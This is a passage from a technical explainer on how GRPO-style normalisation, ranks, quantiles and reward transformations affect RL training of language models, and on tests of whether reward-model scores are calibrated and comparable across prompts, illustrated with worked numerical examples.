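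The group's mean includes the reward that it is subtracted from, which makes each advantage too small. Bay and Yearick show that every advantage in a group of $G$ is $(G-1)/G$ times what it would be with the mean of the other responses. For the medical prompt, this gives an advantage of 50 instead of 100. Because the factor is the same for every response, a higher learning rate makes up the difference.

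Subtracting the mean therefore removes only the offset. Removing it was harmful when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected responses across prompts, but it does no harm here because reinforcement learning does not use the levels.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

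The standard deviation is 50 for the medical prompt and 0.1 for the style prompt, so both pairs become −1 and 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalising two rewards always preserves only the sign of their difference. Normalising a larger group preserves the relative spacing of the rewards, but not how far apart they are. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 on one prompt and 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 on another, which both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

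Graded labels and prices become much less useful at this step, because the division erases their information about the relative size of improvements on different prompts. They can still affect the spacing between the rewards for three or more responses to the same prompt.

Whether this is a loss depends on why the standard deviations differ. The learned reward is at best $u(x,y)/s(x) + C(x)$, the true value divided by the prompt's noise scale, plus an offset. Dividing by the standard deviation removes $s(x)$, because it scales the numerator and the denominator equally. A standardised score therefore does not depend on the noise scale, which is the best argument for division when the units of reward are in doubt.

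Division helps in the earlier example of the tax question and the poem. The true gaps were 2 and 4, but uneven noise produced learned gaps of 2 and 1. Division makes the gaps equal, so their ratio is wrong by a factor of two instead of four. If $\beta$ is set to allow the same total KL divergence as before, training on the equal gaps raises the probability of the better response to 94% on both prompts. The true value rises by 2.64, compared with 2.49 when training on the learned gaps and 2.69 when training on the true ones.

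In the medical and style example, though, the scores were already right, and dividing them trains the policy to treat a stylistic touch as being as important as correcting a dangerous error. GRPO also keeps the KL penalty outside the advantage, as *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, describes. So at the start of training, a $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like a $\beta$ of 5 on the original medical scores and 0.01 on the original style scores.

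The spread of scores also depends on how varied the policy's responses are, so division enlarges the small differences between eight nearly identical responses.

### Rewards for right and wrong answers

Much of the evidence about division comes from maths problems, where a program scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. These rewards have the same unit on every prompt, so division has no uneven units to correct. The dispute is about how division distributes training between prompts.

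If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the standard deviation of its rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 for a problem it solves half the time, and 0.22 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the very easy and very hard problems more than twice the weight of the one solved half the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

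Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length. The main improvement Liu and colleagues report is that wrong answers stop growing longer, which they link to the length term. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation alone.

Bay and Yearick calculated the size of the bias for 215,608 maths problems, using records of how often Llama-3.1-8B had solved each one. Problems that it solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 13.9% of the total gradient without division and 24.7% with it. These figures assume very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. Division made less difference there because such problems often produce a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong, which gives no gradient.

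The bias can be useful. In the same 6,000-problem simulation, the policy learned to solve the hardest quarter of problems 99% of the time with division and 88% without. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so progress on one could not worsen performance on another. A real network uses the same weights for all problems, so extra training on the extremes may worsen its performance on the rest.

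Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as a way of choosing step sizes. They prove, for a simplified policy, that the gradient can change only slowly on prompts with low reward variance, so training can safely take larger steps there. The division automatically makes the steps on those prompts larger. It also counteracts the slow training that Razin and colleagues found when a policy's responses get nearly equal scores.

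One study compared three ways of treating rewards after subtracting the group mean: dividing by the standard deviation for each prompt, dividing by the standard deviation for the whole batch, and not dividing. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, per-prompt division beat both alternatives. After 300 steps it led no division by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, though the lead later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the order was the same on harder problems, but when the model could already solve most of the training problems, the final differences between treatments were within the variation between random seeds.

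*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found almost no effect in an even smaller experiment, which trained a 1B model for 80 steps on similar problems. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. This difference was no larger than the one between seeds. Together, these results suggest that division helps when problems vary in difficulty and many remain unsolved, and matters little otherwise.

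### Rewards from a learned model

A learned reward has errors, and division enlarges them along with the real differences. Suppose the errors in each score have a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model will almost never misrank the medical pair, but it will misrank the style pair 39% of the time. Without division, these mistakes have little effect on the policy because the style scores are so close together, but division makes each one push the policy in the wrong direction as strongly as the correctly ranked medical pair pushes it in the right one.

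Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, make this argument and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it with a learned reward model on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses to each. One version used the quality score alone, and two others multiplied it by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group, in wording or in meaning. GPT-4o judged the results:

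| Reward | AlpacaEval, divided | AlpacaEval, not divided | Arena-Hard writing, divided | Arena-Hard writing, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality and varied wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality and varied meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Dropping the division improved five of the six results, and the change in the sixth was well within the margin of error of 3 to 4 points. Li and colleagues found that dropping it made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

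*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in a prompt's gradient after division by the standard deviation. This limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. The variance is 2,500 for the medical prompt and 0.01 for the style prompt, so, other things being equal, the limit is 250,000 times higher for the style prompt. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), a document-search project, reports an extreme case. Some groups should have had identical rewards, but estimation errors gave them a variance of about 0.00001. Division raised the variance to 1, so training reinforced responses by chance. The project solved the problem by subtracting the mean without dividing.

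A developer who drops the division still needs a sensible overall scale. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* multiplies the centered rewards for every prompt by 6. Its policy learned faster and reached a higher peak reward than it did with per-prompt division.

Forecasting is a clear case where the sizes of the gaps are essential. A forecaster can be penalised by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event with an 80% chance happens, a forecast of 90% has a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 80% has a penalty of 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.64. The bolder forecast is better by 0.03 80% of the time and worse by 0.17 the other 20%, so the honest forecast has the lower average penalty.

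All the forecasts in a group share one outcome, so dividing by the group's standard deviation turns both differences into the same 2 points. The bolder forecast now has the higher average reward because it wins more often. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, found this distortion in practice. Division made the probabilities too extreme and steadily worsened their scores, but measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because the model remained about as good at picking the most likely outcome.

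Not all the evidence is against division, however. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains a recommender on rewards that average the votes of many people. If one person in 40 votes for an item that appears in a single response, division can amplify that vote fortyfold. One 3B model broke down after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. But a 2B model trained stably once the method controlled the length of its lists, and for that model division by prompt gave better results than division by batch.

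### Ranks and quantiles

Division keeps the relative spacing within a group. If the Bradley-Terry curve is wrong or annotators choose carelessly, that spacing is also unreliable, and some developers discard it. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, give the best response in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and space the others evenly between them. For five responses, the two methods can differ a lot:

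| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.54 | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.46 | 2.00 |
| Ranks | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

GRPO makes the second-best response less likely, whereas ranking makes it more likely. If the score of 100 is a reward model error, ranking limits the harm. But if the response that scored 100 is the only medically safe one, ranking still puts it no further ahead of the second-best response than the second-best is ahead of the third.

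Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on summaries and chat. GPT-5 compared the ranked version's answers with those of policies trained by GRPO for the same number of steps. The ranked version won 46% to 62% of comparisons, usually more than half, and reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

Part of that speed may come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues show that the mean squared advantage under ranking is $\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$ times that under GRPO. For their groups of eight this is 1.7, so the typical advantage is about 30% larger, and they report that the policy drifts faster from its starting point. At the step where the ranked policy matched GRPO's best reward, its win rate against the final GRPO policy was only 50% to 53%. Comparing the policies at equal drift would better show whether ranks improve the training signal or only make the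 updates larger.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) replaces each score with its quantile, the probability that a new response from the policy to the same prompt would score lower. The paper uses quantiles to decide when to stop sampling, which allows the same penalty per extra response for every prompt and reward model. If the best response so far is at quantile $q$, one more response raises the best quantile by $(1-q)^2/2$ on average. With a penalty of 0.005 per response, sampling should therefore stop once the best response reaches the 90th percentile.

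Under this rule, training puts as much effort into the style prompt as the medical one, although the possible gain on the style prompt is 500 times smaller. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that when rewards are already comparable across prompts, as when maths answers are scored for correctness, using quantiles makes the system optimise relative performance instead of average accuracy.

### Adding several rewards

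An older proposal changes the shape of the reward instead of its unit. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference response for each prompt and train the policy on

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-sigmoid of the difference between a response's reward and a reference response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. As the response's reward drops below the reference's, this value falls almost in a straight line. As the reward rises above the reference's, the value levels off towards zero.

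The transformation is meant to keep training from strongly favouring tiny improvements. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is about 1.01.

The effect of the transformation depends heavily on the choice of reference. In the table at the start of this section, the reference scores 0 on both prompts, and the transformation reduces the ratio of the gaps from 500 to about 7. If the better response to each prompt were the reference instead, the gaps would be 99.3 and 0.105, and the ratio would rise to about 950. Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they set the reference score to an estimate of the 85th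 percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt.

They tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. According to two AI judges, policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw reward at every level of drift from the starting model. These policies also relied less on features the reward model overrated, such as list formatting. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected, because it shifts the rewards for all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score made the results worse, because the curve then bends at an arbitrary point for each prompt.

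The transformation is most useful when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose people prefer response A to the reference 90% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and prefer response B to it 45% of the time for helpfulness and 99% for harmlessness. The raw log odds add up to 4.4 for both responses, so B's higher harmlessness makes up for its lower helpfulness. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B. If the two judgements are independent, these are the probabilities that each response beats the reference on both qualities. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on the sum of transformed rewards improved on both qualities together more often than policies trained on a weighted sum of raw rewards.

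Normalisation also affects how several rewards combine. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to use software tools, with one reward for choosing the right call and another for writing it in the correct format. With standard GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards in each group, the 1.5B model used the correct format 76% of the time and had an accuracy of 30%. Without the division, it never used the correct format, but its accuracy was still 29%. The division may help because groups of responses that differ only in format have a small spread of rewards, so dividing by it raises their influence on training. *GDPO*'s own method normalises each reward separately before combining them, which raised correct formatting to 81% and accuracy to 33%.

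## Testing whether scores carry more than a ranking

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so accuracy depends only on the order of the scores within each prompt. Adding an offset to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change accuracy, and neither does any distortion that keeps their order, such as changing two tax answers' scores from 2 and 1 to 1,000 and 0. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the scores reflect strength of preference or can be compared across prompts.

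Harder benchmarks also mostly test only the order of scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model one right response and three wrong ones for most prompts. This lowers the score expected by chance from 50% to 25%, but the right response still only has to rank first. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling, which also uses only the order.

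The score predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Policies trained with reward models that scored from about 50% to 69% were almost equally good, while one trained with a reward model that scored 72.9% barely improved on the starting policy. Malik and colleagues attribute the worst results to reward models that were built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Wrongly sized gaps between rewards may not have been the cause, but the problem did not show up in the reward models' accuracy.

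Several other tests can find faults that accuracy misses:

| Test | Sign of failure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loops of comparisons | Log odds around loops don't sum to zero | Many judgements of each pair among three or more responses |
| Calibration | Predicted and observed choice rates differ | One new judgement for each of many pairs |
| Distance correlation | Learned gaps are unrelated to strength | An independent measure of strength |
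| Several right answers | Right answers differ more from each other than from wrong ones | Questions with known right and wrong answers |
| Retraining | Prompts' average scores move between runs | A second training run |
| Acceptability at equal scores | Equal scores mean different things on different prompts | Accept-or-reject labels given by one standard |

### Whether any single score fits the choices

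The first test uses only people's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds around any closed loop of comparisons sum to zero. In the example with uneven attention, they were 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which sum to 2.0. If the three pairs have equal weight, the scores that best fit these log odds by least squares leave an error of 0.67 on each pair. The squared errors sum to 1.33 and the squared log odds to 4.32, so the cyclic share, the part of the pattern that no set of scores can fit, is 31%.

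Chance alone produces some cyclic share, because observed choice rates are never exact. The test therefore has four steps:

1. Estimate the log odds for each pair from its votes.
2. Fit the best single score for each item and calculate the cyclic share.
3. Simulate new votes from the fitted scores, with the same number of votes per pair, and recalculate the share. Repeat this many times.
4. Check how often the simulated share is as large as the observed one.

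Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, with chatbots as the items. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs of chatbots with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in 2,000 simulations. A share this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

The departure is real by this test but small. The best single scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, but some of that is sampling noise, and correcting for it gives a rough estimate of 0.0013 bits. No individual loop stood out, so the votes don't show which chatbots are responsible for the departure.

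The result also depends on how ties are treated, and ties made up 31% of the original votes. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both chatbots, a method Ameli and colleagues describe in earlier work on ranking the Arena's chatbots, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. It disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that many uninformative votes diluted the pattern. But a tie can also accurately record that two answers are equally good, so dropping ties isn't obviously better.

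Uneven attention could explain the cyclic share, but so could pooling comparisons across different kinds of prompts or groups of annotators. Suppose coding prompts rank three chatbots A, B, C, history prompts rank them B, C, A, and poetry prompts rank them C, A, B. Each kind of prompt gives a consistent order, but if the three kinds are equally common, pooling them produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A developer who finds a large cyclic share should therefore repeat the test separately for each kind of prompt and group of annotators before attributing the cycles to uneven attention.

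For a reward model, the items are responses to one prompt, and the usual datasets don't have the necessary judgements. A single pair forms no loop, and one annotator's ranking can't contradict itself when a developer splits it into pairs. Even with 100 separate judgements of each pair in a loop of three, the test can detect only large inconsistencies. With choice rates of 73%, 73% and 88%, the sum of the log odds has a standard error of about 0.44, so only sums more than about 0.9 from zero would stand out from chance variation. It makes sense to run the test on a few dozen prompts and combine the results.

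### Whether predicted choice rates match observed ones

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted choice rates match the observed ones. Across pairs where it predicts a 70% preference, people should choose the favoured response about 70% of the time. One judgement per pair is enough to check this, because the test groups many pairs with similar predictions.

Suppose a model predicts that people will choose its favoured response 70% of the time in 600 pairs and 95% of the time in another 400, but they choose it 68% and 85% of the time. The errors are 2 and 10 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of pairs, is 5.2 points. This average is called the expected calibration error. The gaps between the two responses' scores are 1.1 times too large in the first group and 1.7 times too large in the second, so dividing every gap by one constant can't fully correct the model.

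In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a calibration error of 2.76% for a reward model trained on chatbot users' reactions, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. They fitted a logistic curve to half of the test pairs to convert score gaps into probabilities, then measured the error on the other half. The fit corrects any error in the overall scale of the scores, so the reported figures reflect only the mismatch that remains. The test pairs came from RM-Bench, which marks one response in each pair as correct. The figures therefore measure how closely the probabilities match how often the reward model is right, which may differ from how many people would agree with it.

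Good calibration doesn't show that score gaps measure strength of preference. In the earlier examples, people reject a typo as consistently as they reject dangerous medical advice, so a calibrated model has to give both pairs the same gap.

A model can be calibrated without distinguishing large gaps from small ones. If it scores the responses in every pair 0.5 and −0.5, it always predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred. If it also ranks 73% of pairs correctly, its calibration error is zero.

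Poor calibration also doesn't show that the relative gaps between scores are wrong. Doubling every score changes a prediction of 73% to 88% and ruins the calibration, but it leaves the ratios between gaps unchanged. *ResponseRank* uses this argument to support measuring strength separately, and adds that calibration error combines mistakes about order with mistakes about distance.

### Whether gaps track strength

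The measure that *ResponseRank* proposes is the Pearson distance correlation. Draw two items $X$ and $X'$ at random, take the absolute difference between their true values $u$ and between their learned rewards $r$, and calculate the correlation between the two differences over many draws:

$$\rho = \text{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\; |r(X)-r(X')|\big).$$

A correlation of 1 means that the learned distances follow the true ones along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Here are two invented reward models that rank all four pairs correctly:

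| Pair | True difference | Gap, model A | Gap, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text with and without a typo | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two limericks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two tax answers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A safe and a dangerous painkiller dose | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The true differences average 3 and model A's gaps average 2. Subtracting these averages gives −2, −1, 0 and 3 for the true differences and −1, −1, 0 and 2 for the gaps. The products of the paired values add up to 9, and the squares add up to 14 for the true differences and 6 for the gaps, so the correlation is $9/\sqrt{14 \times 6}$, or 0.98. Model B has the same four gaps in a different order, which gives a correlation of −0.33.

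Multiplying all of a model's rewards by a positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged. Reversing the sign of a gap also leaves it unchanged, because the formula uses absolute differences. If model A ranked the limericks the wrong way round, its accuracy would fall to 75% but its correlation would still be 0.98. In a simulation with 1,000 items, *ResponseRank* confirmed that reversing signs left the correlation at its maximum, while shuffling the sizes of the gaps reduced it to about zero. Calibration error rose in both cases. A developer should therefore report the distance correlation alongside accuracy.

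For chatbot responses, the choice of pairs determines what the correlation measures. A developer can test whether gaps are comparable across prompts by pairing responses to the same prompt and pooling the pairs from many prompts. Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt would miss differences in units between prompts, and pairing responses to different prompts would let the offsets affect the result.

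Nobody knows the true values of real responses, which is the main obstacle to this test. *ResponseRank* suggests a substitute for comparing training methods. Developers train a Bradley-Terry model on a large dataset, treat its rewards as the truth, and test how closely models trained on small parts of the dataset reproduce the distances between its rewards. The justification is that enough data determine Bradley-Terry rewards up to an added constant.

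Using a large model's score gaps as the reference works if the goal is to learn the same gaps from less data. As a test of strength of preference it is circular, because the large model's gaps also reflect how consistently people choose. A model that had correctly learned from annotators' prices that dangerous advice matters more than a typo would score worse for disagreeing with the large model. When the data compare responses only within prompts, the constant added to the scores also differs between prompts, so the large model's gaps can't serve as a reference for pairs that span two prompts.

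Graded labels or stated prices on held-out pairs are a better reference, although both methods have weaknesses. Noise in the reference also lowers the correlation. If half the variance in stated prices were random, even a perfect reward model would reach a correlation of only 0.71, so developers need several annotators per pair to estimate the noise.

For some prompts, we can tell which gaps between scores should be larger without asking anyone how strongly they prefer an answer. RewardBench 2 includes 102 prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". "Red" and "green" are equally good, and both are much better than "brown". On these prompts, a reward model is graded on both whether it scores every right answer above every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest right answers.

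Suppose a model scores red 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.0. The two right answers, red and green, are 0.4 apart, and green is 1.6 above brown, so the model passes both checks. If green scored 1.2 instead, the order would still be right, but the right answers would be 1.8 apart and green only 0.2 above brown. In reinforcement learning, that model would push the policy towards always answering "red" much harder than away from "brown".

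Results on questions with several right answers can differ sharply from accuracy elsewhere. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B averaged 77.1% on the benchmark's five other subsets, and a 70B reward model that Malik and colleagues trained averaged 73.6%. On these questions, the Skywork model scored 67.4% and the 70B model 88.3%. Part of that difference may come from the first check, which tests only the order.

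The second check compares gaps within a single prompt, so it can't detect units or offsets that differ between prompts. It also covers only easy factual questions, and some researchers leave the subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits it because the subset doesn't fit the paper's evaluation method.

### Whether levels are comparable

An easy first check is whether a model's offsets change when it is retrained. A developer trains a second reward model on the same data with a different random seed, puts both models' rewards on the same scale, and has them score several responses to each prompt. Offsets that depend on the seed will show up as differences between the two models' average scores for a prompt.

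Some difference between two models' average scores for a prompt is normal, because the models disagree about individual responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained some of their models with the same settings, the new versions ordered only 81% to 85% of pairs within prompts the same way as the originals. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies within a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.4. With four responses per prompt, this would make the difference between their averages vary across prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If that standard deviation is 1.5, the offsets themselves differ between the models.

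Stable averages are only weak evidence that score levels are comparable across prompts, because two models that both learned to favour long answers will both score essays above short factual answers. Passing the retraining test shows that the levels are reproducible, but checking whether they are right requires human labels.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that, on one set of prompts from HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings but 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores. The models' levels therefore varied for reasons that the ratings don't reflect. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where prompts did differ in average rating, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average rating was 0.40 to 0.58 across models. When they replaced the real prompts with one fixed instruction, the correlation fell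 to between −0.03 and 0.15, even though scores still differed substantially between the groups of responses. The part of a level that tracks human ratings therefore seems to depend on the prompt's text.

They also measured how much errors in the levels matter when a developer selects the best 30% of a pool. They kept each model's ranking within every prompt but used the human ratings to choose how many responses to take from each prompt. This raised the average rating of the selected set by 0.36 to 0.48 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Correcting the rankings as well added only 0.04 to 0.06. The first gain is an upper limit because each response had only one rating, and choosing by those ratings exploits their noise. Still, for this use, accuracy measures the smaller part of the problem. A preliminary experiment found no difference between language models trained on sets selected with and without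 the levels, so it is unclear how much the trained models benefit from better selection.

Peng and colleagues compared reward levels across prompts using 948 responses from real conversations. A language model classified each user's next message as a positive or negative reaction. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random response with a positive reaction has a higher reward than a random one with a negative reaction. If two responses with positive reactions have rewards of 4 and 1, and two with negative reactions have rewards of 2 and 0, the response with the positive reaction has the higher reward in three of the four pairings, so the ROC-AUC is 75%. Adding 5 to every reward for the last response's prompt raises that response's reward from 0 to 5 and lowers the ROC-AUC to 25%, without changing any ranking within a prompt.

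Their own reward model did clearly better on this test than conventional ones trained on comparisons, but it had the advantage of learning from the same kind of label and the same source of conversations as the test. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to select HelpSteer responses, those responses had an average rating of 3.24, within the range for the six other models. Score levels that predict one group of users' satisfaction may not predict another group's ratings.

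A developer who plans to use one cutoff for all prompts can test that cutoff directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. It kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. The newer dataset may contain better responses, so the increase isn't necessarily an error. The share of bad responses among those kept is more informative. When they chose a threshold to limit that share, the share stayed within 5 percentage points of its original value for four of the six models.

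Even the share of bad responses depends partly on how many good ones the language model writes for each kind of prompt. The definition of comparable levels suggests a stricter procedure, in which annotators judge whether responses to several kinds of prompt are acceptable by the same written standard, and the developer compares only responses with similar scores. If 80% of the tax answers that score between 1 and 2 are acceptable but only 40% of the medical answers in that range are, the levels are not comparable, and a shared cutoff would let through too many bad medical answers. With 100 labelled responses of each kind in the range, the standard error of that difference is about 6 percentage points, so a 40-point gap would be clear.
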